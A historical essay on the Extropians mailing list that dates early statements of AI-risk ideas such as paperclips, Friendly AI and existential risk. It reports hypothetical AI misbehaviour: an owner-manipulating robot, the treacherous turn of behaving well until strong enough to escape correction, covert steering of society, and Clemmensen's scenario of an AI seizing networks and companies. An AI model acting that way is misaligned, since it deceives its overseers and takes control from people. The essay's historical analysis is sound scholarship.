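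| Version of "The Age of Robots" | Date | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Article | June 1993 | Moravec's web copy |
| Draft of chapter 4, posted to the list | July 1993 | Extracts quoted in replies |
| Paper in the proceedings of Extro '94, the Institute's first conference | April 1994 | Printed volume, pp. 84–100, which Moravec's university lists |
| Chapter 5 of his next book | 1998 | The book, and a web page, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 5* |

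The change of chapter number can mislead anyone following up a reference. In July 1993 chapter 5 was "The Age of Mind", also the title of the whole book. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Blair, who had read a draft, expected the book early in 1994, but it was years late. A 1997 list message, *FYI: H. Moravec update (II)*, forwarded Moravec's news that he was still rewriting and that his editor disliked the title "Mind Age".

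Moravec's website also has an older article, *The Universal Robot*, from July 1991, two years before the surviving digests. In it, he wrote that robot slaves would slowly develop "a volition and purposes of their own".

### Hanson's selection and the FAQ

Subscribers sometimes picked out posts that a historian would otherwise have to find. Hanson selected 15 from a September 1998 debate about Vinge's idea of the singularity. Few people will read the whole month of mail instead, so later readers are likely to know the debate mainly through his selection.

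A selection like this favours complete, well-argued messages. It tends to lose the brief objections, jokes and unanswered questions, which often show more clearly what most subscribers took for granted. Hanson also had his own views on the subject. This doesn't make the selection unfair, and a historian can check it against the rest of that month's messages, which are in the public archive. If members had followed More's 1996 suggestion to repost only their most significant old messages, no such check would have been possible for the private years.

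The Extropian FAQ, a set of standard answers for newcomers, has entries on the singularity. These are good evidence of how the group wanted to explain the word, but weaker evidence of what subscribers believed, because an FAQ has to give a settled answer and people on the list used the word in at least two senses. An FAQ can also change without notice, so a citation should name a saved copy and its date.

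### What other lists preserved

On 5 June 1994 James Wilson, who signed himself NetSurfer, forwarded the list's weekly statistics to Cypherpunks. They are a rare measurement of traffic in the private years, and show 24 messages from 21 people, totalling 61,156 bytes. A single digest in July 1993 had carried 52,354 bytes and covered less than fifteen hours of mail. Cromwell had put the traffic at about 50 messages a day in January 1994, so by these figures it had fallen by more than 90% in five months.

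The heading on these figures covers twelve days, from 23 May to 3 June, but the program divided the total by seven to get the daily average. Only three people posted twice and nobody posted more than twice, although in most email arguments the same few people keep answering each other. A program that missed most of the messages could have produced this pattern.

Wilson told Tim May that the list "sure has quieted down since your departure", but he may only have been reacting to the numbers. May's secondhand report of an even quieter list in January 1996 also suggests a real decline, which may have begun by the spring of 1994.

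SL4, a later mailing list that Yudkowsky founded to discuss superintelligent machines, preserved the full text of Dan Clemmensen's first paper on the singularity. Clemmensen told subscribers on 19 January 2002 that the paper was lost. Less than seven hours later, Damien Broderick replied, "Not lost, I caught it", and posted the text.

*Paths to the Singularity* (Clemmensen 1996) gives 20 April 1996 as the date of its last revision, three months before the public archive begins. The date is believable because Clemmensen remembered the year as 1996 before he saw a copy, and because the paper mentions a search on AltaVista, which opened in December 1995.

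He expected the first superhuman intelligence to be a collaboration between one or more people and software running on the internet. It would rewrite its own software and take over all the computers on the network within a few hours. Then it would buy control of suitable companies and order automated machine tools from them. He thought a human-level intelligence would need between a few days and three weeks for this stage, and the superhuman one perhaps only hours. After that it could build nanotechnology, and nobody could predict what it would do.

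Clemmensen wrote that the resulting entity, which he called S, might end all human life. He nevertheless wanted people to create it as soon as possible:

1. If S is going to be bad, delay will probably not prevent it.
2. If S is going to be good, everyone who dies during the delay misses the benefits.
3. Delaying in order to design a good S is futile, because another group will get there first or the design will make no difference to how S turns out.

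His count of the costs is weak because it includes the people who would die waiting for a good S, but not the years of life that everyone would gain if a bad one arrived later. His third point is also hard to reconcile with another passage, in which he worried that the racist or fundamentalist views of the machine's first human partners could affect it, at least until it outgrew them. The paper is valuable because it shows that he considered and rejected the idea of building a good superintelligence on purpose, in a period from which almost all of the list's messages are missing. It does not show that the Extropians had discussed the idea.

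### What members remember

Clemmensen's complaint about the lost paper also shows how unreliable memory can be, even of one's own work after less than six years. He recalled having believed in 1996 "that we needed new peripherals", but he had written in the paper, "Today's hardware probably suffices, but new software is needed." He may have been thinking of another version, or of the eyeglass displays that he expected to come later.

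Former Extropians are now recalling events from more than thirty years ago. In 2014, when Prisco asked for memories of the list's cryptography debates, Anders Sandberg admitted in Turing Church, "I don't remember much of the discussions". More confident recollections, including McFadzean's 2025 history, need checking against sources with known dates.

In *A conversation with Max More*, Prisco summarised a recent talk in which he and More recalled that the list had explored cryptocurrency and smart contracts long before most people had heard of them. Articles in the magazine support this timing. Finney wrote about electronic cash in issue 10, and Nick Szabo wrote about smart contracts in issue 16, about five years before the 2001 conference talk that Prisco had cited in his older article. This does not prove that either idea began on the list. The summary is in Prisco's words, so any quotation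 from More should come from the recording, which lasts over an hour.

Prisco wrote in the same summary that More started the magazine, without mentioning Tom Bell, who wrote the editorials in issues 3, 4 and 5. Prisco also remembered the period's forecasts as unrealistically optimistic, but this is only partly true of Moravec's. In the 1993 article, Moravec expected general-purpose robots with about the brainpower of a reptile between 2000 and 2010, which was too early. He expected robots with general human competence between 2030 and 2040, which no longer looks unrealistic.

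The magazine also makes the Institute's founding date less certain. Vita-More wrote in 2006 that More and Bell had formed it in 1990, but issue 9 has an article by More called "Extropy Institute (ExI) Launches". The next issue is from March 1993, so issue 9 probably came out in 1992. Perhaps the founders agreed on an institute in 1990 and opened it to members two years later. In that case the mailing list is older than the public launch of the organisation that ran it. The article, which is in the scan of issue 9, may settle the date.

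## Tracing four AI risk ideas to their earliest surviving statements

Together, the archive, the 1993 digests and the outside sources are good enough to test some familiar claims about who first thought of four ideas: a machine that goes wrong because it tries to obey or please its owner, a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human's) that fills the world with paperclips, the term "Friendly AI", and "existential risk" as a category of danger.

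In each case the term, the idea and the argument may have different dates. People worried about human extinction long before anyone called it an existential risk, so a search for that phrase would date the worry much too late. An idea can also be around for years before anyone argues for it. A story about a robot uprising contains the idea that machines might rebel, but it doesn't make an argument unless it explains why they would want to.

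### Machines that obey or please their owners

An AI could achieve a goal in a way that the people who set it never wanted. Histories usually trace this idea to fiction, not to the list. In his timeline, Muehlhauser called it "perverse instantiation", a term Nick Bostrom later introduced, and dated it to 1947, when Jack Williamson published the story "With Folded Hands". Williamson's robots have a Prime Directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", and they follow it so thoroughly that they interfere in every part of life and lobotomise people who resist.

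In a 1959 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed giving machines the aim of serving human beings. Williamson had illustrated the objection to this aim twelve years earlier, in his story where machines pursuing it ruin everybody's life. By 1970 Good doubted that people could simply switch off a superintelligent machine, because it would outwit them, and he concluded that they would have to get its motives right.

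The philosopher Laszlo Versenyi explained in 1974 why this would be hard. A robot slave would be perfectly safe, he wrote, only if its builders had "an exact knowledge of all our purposes, needs, desires", including future ones. He also credited Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, with the paradox that people want a machine to think for itself and yet seek only what they want. Peter McCluskey raised much the same difficulty in July 1993, when he doubted that anyone could fully reward a neural network for both independent thought and servility. He may well have reached the idea independently.

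The earliest readable statement on the list is Steve Witham's objection to a robot that feels good when its owner is happy, in the digest of 27 July 1993. Edgar Swank's post on dangerous slaves followed four days later. Hanson's phrase "insolent AI", from 16 July, is earlier but seems to refer to disobedience, the opposite fault.

Witham's point was also narrower than Williamson's. Williamson's robots do harm while sincerely guarding people, whereas Witham's slave has a reason to manipulate its owner, because its reward comes from the owner's happiness. That argument may have started on the list, though Witham could have been repeating an earlier post that is now lost.

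The general idea is at least 46 years older than the Extropians digests, and much older if stories about magic count. In Goethe's 1797 poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a broom ordered to fetch water keeps fetching it until it has flooded the house.

### Paperclips

In the best-known version of the paperclip maximizer thought experiment, somebody builds a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and it turns the Earth into paperclips. An older page on the discussion site LessWrong, *Paperclip maximizer*, gives the origin as "First described by Bostrom (2003)". A later revision of the site's newer page, *paperclip maximizer*, replaced a reference to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom in about 2003 with the claim that Yudkowsky mentioned the idea first, on the Extropians list.

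The message behind the new claim survives in Dai's mirror. Yudkowsky sent it to the list on 11 March 2003, and it describes "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Nobody has found an earlier message in the mirror that uses paperclips this way.

But he used the example only in passing, while explaining that the hostile AIs he had in mind would lack certain qualities that might have made them less disturbing. Elsewhere in the thread he described AIXI-tl, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, as superhumanly effective, hostile and nonsentient. He seems to have meant that a machine could destroy people without having an inner life. He did not explain in that sentence how anyone would come to build such a machine or what it would do to the Earth.

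*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) uses paperclips to explain two ideas. The first is that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives, since its only goal could be "something completely arbitrary", such as making paperclips. The second is that well-meaning programmers could make a mistake in designing the machine's goals. In Bostrom's example, the machine then transforms "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

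Bostrom also argued that the machine would not abandon its goal, because a mind judges its options by the goals it has now. If it wants X and expects that changing itself to want Y would make X less likely, it will not make the change. He used this argument to reassure readers that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, but it applies equally to one whose goal is to make paperclips.

Bostrom presented the paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003. Internet Archive copies of his homepage show that he put it online between 29 July and 5 August. Yudkowsky's message is therefore almost five months older than the public paper. It may not be older than the manuscript, because conference papers are normally due months in advance. Bostrom cited two of Yudkowsky's works but credited nobody for the paperclips. The two men knew each other's work and could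 have talked about the example, or each could have picked a dull household object independently.

Anyone quoting the paper should use the printed proceedings or a capture from August 2003. The current web page is a "slightly revised version", and one of its references has a web address that Yudkowsky's institute did not use until about ten years later, so somebody has edited the page since.

Yudkowsky believes he wrote an even earlier message. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, describing it as a post about losing control of an AI's goals, with the result that tiny molecules shaped like paperclips satisfy those goals most efficiently. Nobody is known to have collected the money. The March 2003 passage does not mention molecules. The post he remembers may have gone to a private list, or he may have merged an old message with later explanations, much as Dan Clemmensen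 misremembered his own paper.

His recollection changes the lesson. In Bostrom's version, the programmers give the machine a bad goal. Yudkowsky has since said he meant a case in which people aim for one goal but the machine's internal workings settle on another that looks random to them. AI safety researchers now call Bostrom's case a failure of outer alignment and Yudkowsky's a failure of inner alignment. The March 2003 sentence fits either reading, so it doesn't show which he had in mind at the time.

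The idea that a harmless-sounding goal could have disastrous results is older than the paperclip example, and the list helps to date it. On 24 October 2000, in *Re: \`friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky reported a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky had said something to the effect that an AI asked to prove Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, might wipe everyone out to stop them interfering. Yudkowsky thought that Minsky "hasn't gotten very far". The message is good evidence that Minsky was using such an example by October 2000, but weak evidence of his exact words.

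*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) describes a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. People die because the machine uses their atoms, whereas in Minsky's version they die because they might get in the way. Bostrom's example contains most of the paperclip story, but the machine's goal is to solve a mathematical problem instead of making paperclips. According to Muehlhauser, Good had raised the possibility of a superintelligent machine pursuing something pointless as early as 1970.

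Yudkowsky therefore wrote the earliest surviving mention of the paperclips, and Bostrom wrote the earliest surviving argument that uses them. Neither Yudkowsky's sentence nor Bostrom's paper contains the phrase "paperclip maximizer", so it must have first appeared elsewhere.

### "Friendly AI"

A Friendly AI is a superintelligence whose goals lead it to benefit people. The Alignment Forum's *friendly artificial intelligence* credits the term to Yudkowsky and notes that "AI alignment" replaced it from about 2015. Yudkowsky probably did coin the term, but the early evidence mixes his words with those of other subscribers.

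The idea of Friendly AI appeared on the list before the name did. On 7 December 1998 Bostrom (1998) argued that a superintelligence would be able to work out what people meant by words such as "good" and "right", and that people should build a moral system into it. Yudkowsky, who later named Friendly AI, had called this "exactly the wrong answer". In a message of 6 November 2000, he admitted that he used to be "somewhat cavalier about the issue of Friendly AI". He had assumed that morality was objective, so a sufficiently intelligent machine could discover it without help.

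The word "friendly" appears, as an ordinary adjective rather than a technical term, in a subject line from the beginning of September 2000, "Why would AI want to be friendly?" The thread grew out of one congratulating Yudkowsky and his colleague Brian Atkins. On 5 September Yudkowsky replied to Hal Finney, who thought that programmers would have to direct an AI in its early stages because it could not choose its own goals. All the messages by Yudkowsky that a search finds in this thread are replies, so someone else may have been the first to put "AI" and "friendly" in the same line.

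By 24 September Yudkowsky had complained that he had been explaining this for weeks and that nobody was "even bothering to distinguish between subgoals and supergoals". The complaint survives in a reply from Samantha Atkins, which Yudkowsky then answered. A supergoal is something a system pursues for its own sake, and a subgoal is a step towards it. The distinction was central to his argument because a machine that treats friendliness only as a subgoal has reason to drop it as soon as it stops being useful.

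Yudkowsky wrote "Friendly AI" with a capital F in the message of 24 October 2000 that reports Minsky's remark. Searches of the Extropians list turn up no earlier use with the capital, but the message shows that this was not the first. In it, Yudkowsky mentioned exchanging comments "on Friendly AI" with Ben Goertzel on the SL4 list, and an unpublished section with that title in his design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Brian Atkins, whom he was answering, had written of a talk "on friendly AI" at a recent meeting of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. Somebody had also put the phrase in inverted commas in the subject line, as people do with an unfamiliar expression.

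The novelist Damien Broderick doubted that mainstream researchers would welcome the idea. He wrote that they would see it as premature, like designing a horse-drawn buggy with a windscreen that could survive the sound barrier. Yudkowsky compared this with an old objection to grey goo, that nanomachines could not escape into nature any more than a car could learn to live on tree sap. He replied that he would start worrying about cars the day they learned to reproduce.

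When Yudkowsky circulated a draft for comment in April 2001, he recalled announcing a paper called "Friendly AI" the previous September. A search of the raw messages for September 2000, on both lists, would probably turn up a use of the term several weeks before the October message. The finished work, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, came out on 15 June 2001. Bostrom's paperclip paper cites it with the date 2003, so dating the term from that citation would put it at least two years late.

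The term almost certainly dates from 2000, and Yudkowsky almost certainly established it as a term. Good had already stated the aim in 1959.

### "Existential risk"

According to the Alignment Forum's page *existential risk*, Bostrom introduced the term in his 2002 paper, where he defined it as a risk that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The list contains an earlier use, from 12 May 2001, when Bostrom told subscribers in a message titled *Existential Risks* that he had a presentable version of the paper (Bostrom 2001). He had already given the paper at a Foresight meeting, so the audience there had presumably heard the term before subscribers read it.

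This date is unusually reliable because the archived page was not rebuilt in November 2002. Its footer shows that Hypermail generated it on 28 May 2001, so the message existed by then even if Bostrom's computer had the wrong date.

The paper's wording is harder to date, because Bostrom revised it before publication. The abstract he posted in 2001 describes threats that could "ruin the potential of human civilization for all time to come", while the published abstract refers to the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. A passage from the 2002 version, such as the one about a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator, can therefore be dated to May 2001 only if it also appears in the draft.

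Hanson had already made a list of catastrophes in 1993. A message in the archive's September 2000 folder, *Doomsday scenarios*, seems to reproduce a journalist's article that discussed Minsky's vision of people merging with machines as a possible end of humanity. In March 1999 den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, quoted Yudkowsky's estimate that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it". Yudkowsky's main fear at the time was a war fought with nanotechnology, and he wanted superhuman AI quickly to prevent it, while den Otter's own solution was a spacecraft. Yudkowsky's estimate was therefore part of a case for building AI, not an early warning about it.

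Bostrom contributed a definition of existential risk. He sorted risks into six types by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and whether the victims can recover (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. A terminal risk need not kill its victims, so the category includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they could have achieved. Earlier lists of ways the world might end would generally have missed such cases.

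People quickly adopted the category. In the February 2002 folder, in the thread *Re: Top 10 ways the world will end*, Brian Atkins called the paper one of the "more definitive works in this area". He was replying to Finney, who had named runaway AI among the most likely causes of human extinction within a century.

The similar phrase "existential threat" was in use earlier. It began to spread between the 1960s and the 1980s, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of existential risk*, though people often use it for a danger to one country. The historian Thomas Moynihan has written about the longer history of the idea that humanity could lose its whole future. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, he said he had found hundreds of books on the history of apocalypse but none on the history of human extinction.

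Bostrom's claim to have introduced the category of existential risk holds up, and the category dates from 12 May 2001 at the latest. His claim to have coined the phrase is weaker, because someone may have used it earlier in another sense.

| Case | Word | Idea | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient machines | No fixed term | Williamson, 1947 | Witham on manipulating a happy owner, by 27 July 1993 |
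| Paperclips | Yudkowsky, 11 March 2003 | Good on pointless goals, 1970 | Bostrom, by 5 August 2003 |
| Friendly AI | Yudkowsky, 24 October 2000; probably September | Good, 1959 | Yudkowsky on subgoals and supergoals, by 24 September 2000 |
| Existential risk | Bostrom, 12 May 2001 | Older than the list | Bostrom, 12 May 2001 |

These are the earliest statements found so far, and several of them could move.

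### How far back an origin may lie

Palaeontologists have a similar problem. The oldest known fossil of a species is almost certainly younger than the species, because the first animals are very unlikely to have left fossils that somebody later found. Strauss and Sadler (1989), in *Classical confidence intervals and Bayesian probability estimates*, used the number of known fossils and the period those fossils span to work out how much earlier a species might have begun, or how much later it might have ended.

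The formula for one end of the range is:

E = R × ((1 − C)^(−1/(n − 1)) − 1)

Here n is the number of finds, R is the time between the first and last of them, C is the confidence level, and E is how far to extend the range. Gingerich and Uhen, in *Classical Confidence Intervals for Temporal Ranges*, gave a simple derivation, which works just as well for mentions of an idea:

1. Suppose that the idea began E months before its first known mention, and that mentions fall at random between then and the last one.
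2. The last mention fixes the end of the period, which leaves n − 1 others.
3. Each of these has a probability of R/(R + E) of falling in the known range, so the probability that they all do is (R/(R + E))^(n − 1).
4. Set this equal to 1 − C, the chance of error that the researcher will accept, and solve for E.

For ten mentions over 24 months, at 95 per cent confidence, the chance of error is 0.05, and 0.05 to the power of −1/9 is about 1.395. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 24 gives about 9.5 months. If the first known mention were from October 2000, the idea could plausibly go back to the beginning of that year.

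The result depends heavily on the number of mentions:

| Mentions over 24 months | Extension at 80% confidence | Extension at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 months | 456 months |
| 3 | 30 months | 83 months |
| 6 | 9 months | 20 months |
| 10 | 4.7 months | 9.5 months |
| 20 | 2.1 months | 4.1 months |
| 50 | 0.8 months | 1.5 months |

With only two mentions, the extension is 38 years, so a researcher can infer almost nothing about when the idea began. For a single best guess, Strauss and Sadler recommended extending the range by the average gap between finds. Ten mentions over 24 months have nine gaps averaging 2.7 months, so the extension would be 2.7 months.

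The 95 per cent figure means that if researchers used the method on many ideas that met its conditions, the extended range would include the true start 95 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that this particular idea began in those 9.5 months, because the starting date is fixed and chance affects only which mentions survive. To calculate that probability, a researcher would need a Bayesian method, which begins with an assumption about how likely each starting date was before looking at the evidence.

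### Why the formula fails on the list

Applying this to an email archive is only an illustration, because the conditions rarely hold. Strauss and Sadler checked the conditions for ammonites, extinct shelled relatives of squid, from Seymour Island in Antarctica. The rock there was much the same throughout and collectors had searched it uniformly, so it was reasonable to treat the finds as random. The gaps between finds also roughly matched the pattern expected from chance.

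The Extropians' public archive instead begins abruptly. Suppose that subscribers first discussed an idea in August 1991, the month Finney joined, and that the archive has ten mentions of it between late July 1996 and late July 1998. The formula would extend the range back to October 1995. The true start would be about 59 months before the first archived mention, over six times as far back as the formula allows. A researcher could not detect this from the ten dates, because the archive would contain none of the earlier mentions, however many there were.

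Later methods don't solve the problem. *Confidence intervals on stratigraphic ranges with nonrandom distributions of fossil horizons* describes a method that lets the chance of finding a fossil vary through the rock, but only where collectors have sampled more or less continuously, and it treats a major gap in the rock separately. *Adaptive Credible Intervals On Stratigraphic Ranges When Recovery Potential Is Unknown* estimates the changing chance of a find from the positions of the finds themselves, which might help with a list that gradually became busier. But public messages from after July 1996 contain no information about how often people mentioned an idea in private before then.

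"Friendly AI" and "existential risk" are safer cases, because years of public messages come before their first known uses. But the formula is hardly necessary for them, since anyone can download and search those earlier messages. It fails for the private years, where it would be most useful because the text is missing.

Clustering causes a different error, because an email thread produces many mentions at once, each prompting the next. Three of Yudkowsky's messages from 5 September 2000 are about why an AI would be friendly: his answer to Finney at 12:12, a reply to Michael Lorrey at 12:19 and another to Lorrey at 15:55. If these count as three independent finds, the formula extends their 3.7-hour range back by less than 13 hours and puts the start of the idea, with 95 per cent confidence, no earlier than about 23:20 the night before. That is too late, because Bostrom was already arguing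 about building morality into a superintelligence in 1998.

It is better to count threads than messages. If ten mentions over two years came from three threads, n would be 3, and the extension would grow from 9.5 months to almost seven years. Even threads are not fully independent, because the same few people often started them, and a conference or a new book could prompt several in a month.

A new term also tends to become more common as people pick it up, so its first months produce fewer mentions than the formula predicts, and the calculated start is too late. The list's growth has the same effect, because an idea that held a constant share of the discussion would still have fewer mentions in the quieter early years.

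And at best, the formula estimates when subscribers began to mention an idea on the list. A researcher could not trace an idea back to Good in 1959 or Williamson in 1947 by any calculation from the dates of the list's messages.

### How dictionaries treat a first citation

Editors of historical dictionaries have long dealt with this problem, and they do not try to calculate the missing time. The *Oxford English Dictionary* gives dated quotations for each sense of a word, starting with the earliest its editors have. They treat the first quotation as the earliest evidence so far, not as the moment somebody coined the word, and can replace it when a reader sends in an older example.

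Lexicographers also date each sense of a word separately. A historian of "Friendly AI" needs to do the same, because "friendly" as an ordinary adjective is centuries older than "Friendly" as a property of a machine's goals. For texts that survive only in later copies, a historical dictionary can give two dates, one for the composition and one for the manuscript. Bostrom's revised web page should be dated in a similar way.

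A dictionary entry is in one respect a poor model for a history of ideas, because it traces words. Good's 1959 passage contains the aim of "Friendly AI" but would not belong in an entry for that term. A history of ideas has to include such passages, and finding them takes reading as well as searching.

Antedating works best as a routine in which a researcher starts from the earliest known example, searches backwards for the phrase and its likely variants, and follows quoted lines to the messages they came from. The researcher then checks the date and reads enough of the discussion to be sure of the meaning. It also helps to record which copies and words the search covered. Other people can then test and improve a claim such as "the earliest mention of paperclips found in Dai's mirror", instead of having to take "the first mention of paperclips" on trust.

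Further searching can easily turn up an earlier date for an idea. For example, when someone had the AI model Claude search SL4's 21,302 messages, the earliest discussion of the paperclip idea it found was from June 2004. But Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, had already discussed a "paperclip optimization process" there on 15 February. That message also contains evidence of an older one, a line about "transforming everything in sight into paperclips" that has two angle brackets in front of it because Keith Henson had quoted it from an earlier post in the same argument.

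## How histories and former members have used the archive

Most people who write about the Extropians want to show that a small email list in the 1990s produced the ideas, or the people, behind today's concern about AI. They care less about who first used a phrase. The early date of a message cannot by itself prove that the list had this influence, and several of these writers have relied more on the magazine, the conferences or their own memories than on the messages.

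### Muehlhauser's timeline

Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline is the most careful of these histories, but none of its entries is a message from the list. The entries run from 1863, when Samuel Butler worried that machines would replace people as the planet's dominant agents, to Vinge's 1993 paper. In a closing note, Muehlhauser wrote that subscribers had proposed many important new ideas in hundreds of discussions, and that Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and others had later developed them in public.

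He gave no examples, but the public archive partly supports his claim. Bostrom told the list about existential risk before his paper came out, and Yudkowsky argued about Friendly AI there months before he published on it. Other arguments that seem to have originated on the list were older. In March 1999 Yudkowsky wanted superhuman AI quickly, to prevent a nanotechnology war. Muehlhauser found the same kind of reasoning in Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), where AI is itself a threat but people may need to develop it quickly to deal with other threats. That book was near the top of the Institute's reading list.

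Muehlhauser also wrote, mistakenly, that the discussions from before 1998 were private. As Dai noticed, they had been public for almost a year and a half by then. The list was quieter in that period than it later became, but the archive's message numbers had already reached 17,846 in November 1997, so Muehlhauser's upload probably left out about 19,000 public messages, or roughly one in seven of Kane's 130,000.

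Muehlhauser called publishing the early years "a nearly impossible task" because it would need permission from everyone involved. This is true of a complete archive, but under Hanson's 1996 plan a partial one would have needed permission only from the people whose words it included, and any subscriber could have released his own posts without asking anybody. A researcher who took Muehlhauser's note at face value might never write to the people who said they had kept copies, much like one who made the common mistake of thinking that the messages from the private years no longer exist.

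In Muehlhauser's defence, he never said that anyone had destroyed the messages, and nobody volunteered for the job in sixteen years, which suggests that it really was hard. He also put what he had online, and Dai built his mirror in response.

### New names for old ideas

Muehlhauser labelled much of the early material he covered with terms that Bostrom introduced decades later. For example, *The Adolescence of P-1*, a 1977 novel by Thomas J. Ryan, is about a computer program that spreads from machine to machine and becomes intelligent. Muehlhauser used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when the program fakes its own death to gain power in secret.

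In Bostrom's treacherous turn, a machine behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or switch it off, and stops once it is strong enough to win. Ryan's program also deceives people until it is strong, but it does so by hiding. Bostrom's version is more worrying for anyone who plans to test an AI before trusting it, because such a machine would pass the test.

A commenter on the timeline went further and suggested that the mathematician John von Neumann, in a 1948 lecture, may have been the first to talk explicitly about machines creating machines more intelligent than themselves. In the quoted passage, von Neumann thought that automata below a certain level of "complication" could build only simpler ones, but that those above it could copy themselves "or even construct higher entities". He may have had intelligence in mind, but he didn't mention it, and a more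 complicated machine isn't necessarily more intelligent.

The labels help readers who know the modern debate quickly find earlier ideas related to it, and Muehlhauser named the later author each time. He also called von Neumann's idea a "precursor", which is fair. The risk is that somebody will copy a label and leave out the original wording. For example, a historian could easily file Hanson's mention of "insolent AI" on the list under loss of human control, even though Hanson never explained what he meant.

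### Dai's doubts about the project

Dai told Muehlhauser that the timeline might not have been worth the time it took to write. He thought that most of its readers had no strong interest in history for its own sake, and that knowing who first came up with an argument did little to show what people should do now to make the arrival of superhuman AI go well. He said he might be missing the point and asked Muehlhauser to explain it.

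Muehlhauser replied that his research and editing assistants had done most of the work, and gave two reasons for having it done. First, he had thought there was a remote chance of finding a good idea in the old literature that he had not seen elsewhere, though he found none. Second, the work would give people a more accurate picture of how the ideas developed and how many thinkers were involved. This could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and improve predictions about how often people reach conclusions about AI risk independently.

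Muehlhauser had also published a general history of AI risk, whose section on Yudkowsky briefly described his childhood. One reader reported that this concrete summary had cut his hero worship of Yudkowsky by 20 to 40 per cent, but others complained that it read like a school textbook and placed a living colleague among the great figures of history. A chronological list of ideas probably deflates reputations more than a series of short biographies does.

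The point about independent discovery is stronger. If Laszlo Versenyi in 1974 and Peter McCluskey in 1993 separately saw how hard it would be to make a thinking machine servile, then people tend to notice the problem once they think about the subject. The Extropians list would matter less as an origin, because somebody would have raised the problem anyway. But a timeline can't show whether the two discoveries were independent, since McCluskey may have read Versenyi.

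The history needs to be accurate because people use it in arguments about AI risk. Some take the age of the worry as a sign that it is serious, and others take its origin among science-fiction readers as a sign that it is not. Dai's objection still has some force, since people can work on making AI safe without knowing who first mentioned paperclips.

### What Tabarrok found in 1996

Maxwell Tabarrok spent much more time in the archive. In *a double feature on the extropians*, he introduced two essays, one based on a long reading of the list's old messages. He was "constantly surprised" by how much of the modern debate about AI and existential risk the list's subscribers had already covered in 1996.

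Messages that support him are easy to find. In *Thinking about the future*, Eric Watt Forste (1996) answered someone who had imagined a machine a million times faster than any human brain. This person wrote that such a machine might steer a whole society through subtle suggestions that each seemed reasonable, while looking "as if it were a perfectly decent machine". Forste replied that he had no doubt a superintelligence could do this.

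People who test AI systems today share this worry, since they have to ask whether good behaviour is sincere and whether a persuasive system could shift public opinion unnoticed. But the passage is only a few sentences long, and the writer did not explain there why the machine would want to manipulate anybody or how people might find out. It is better evidence that subscribers had the idea than that they had worked through the argument.

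Readers can also easily credit the idea to the wrong person. The surviving text of Forste's message no longer includes the name of the person he was quoting, so a search for early warnings about manipulation would turn up only Forste's name. The quoted writer used the shorthand ">AI" for artificial intelligence beyond the human level. A search for "superintelligence" would miss this, and a search for ">AI" would also find every quoted line that begins with "AI", because email programs marked quotations with the same bracket.

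Tabarrok's date could also easily give readers the impression that the debate began in 1996, though Tabarrok did not say that, and the word "already" allows for an earlier start. The public archive covers only about the last five months of 1996. The list averaged about 1,100 messages a month between then and November 1997, so those five months probably hold fewer than 6,000. If a reader can find much of the modern debate in so few messages, subscribers had probably been having it for some time, and the digests from 1993 confirm that they had. The debate becomes easy to read in 1996, when the public archive begins.

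Other dates can lead to the same mistake. Goertzel dated the email list to 1991 and the Extropians' website to 1996, which is also the year the archive begins. Anyone who discovered the group through the web could therefore reasonably have concluded that the list began in 1996 too.

Tabarrok's second essay revisits forecasts from 1995, in which Eric Drexler, Nick Szabo and five others estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would be consuming asteroids. The list was private then, so the public archive cannot be the source of the forecasts. The most likely source is the Institute's magazine. Dated forecasts are among the most useful records the Extropians left, because a historian can check them against events without having to interpret what anyone meant. But the seven people who put their names to these forecasts may have been more confident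 than the average subscriber.

### Famous names

Accounts of the list tend to name its famous members. Tabarrok names Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson, Drexler, Minsky and "all three of the likely candidates" for Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, by which he meant Finney, Dai and Szabo. A commenter on *a double feature on the extropians* disputed the claim about Nakamoto, citing a video investigation that made a decent case for a British man not among the three.

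Minsky's inclusion is also doubtful evidence of what the list achieved. His remark about an AI that might wipe everyone out while proving a theorem is one of the more important things in the archive, but it was Yudkowsky who reported it there. Minsky had already been famous for decades, and his idea did not start on the list.

Jules Evans gave a grander account, quoted in (Roughly) Daily's *Posts Tagged ‘extropianism’*. He said the list had only about 100 people and was arguably the greatest concentration of brain power since fifth-century Athens. He named Moravec, Drexler, Yudkowsky, More and Bostrom, among others.

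Evans's figure of 100 subscribers may be right for some early moment, and it doesn't strictly contradict Kane's count of about 2,000 authors, which covers almost seven years. But Evans's roster doesn't belong to that same moment. Moravec was posting in July 1993, when Yudkowsky was 13. By 1997 Yudkowsky was a regular, and somebody else was forwarding Moravec's news to the list. Nobody has shown that these men were ever on the list together, let alone when it had 100 subscribers.

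Rosters also gain names as people repeat them. *The Subculture*, from a book on the history of Bitcoin, says More and Bell published the first issue of *Extropy* in the autumn of 1988. It names the physicist Richard Feynman among the magazine's subscribers, although he had died that February.

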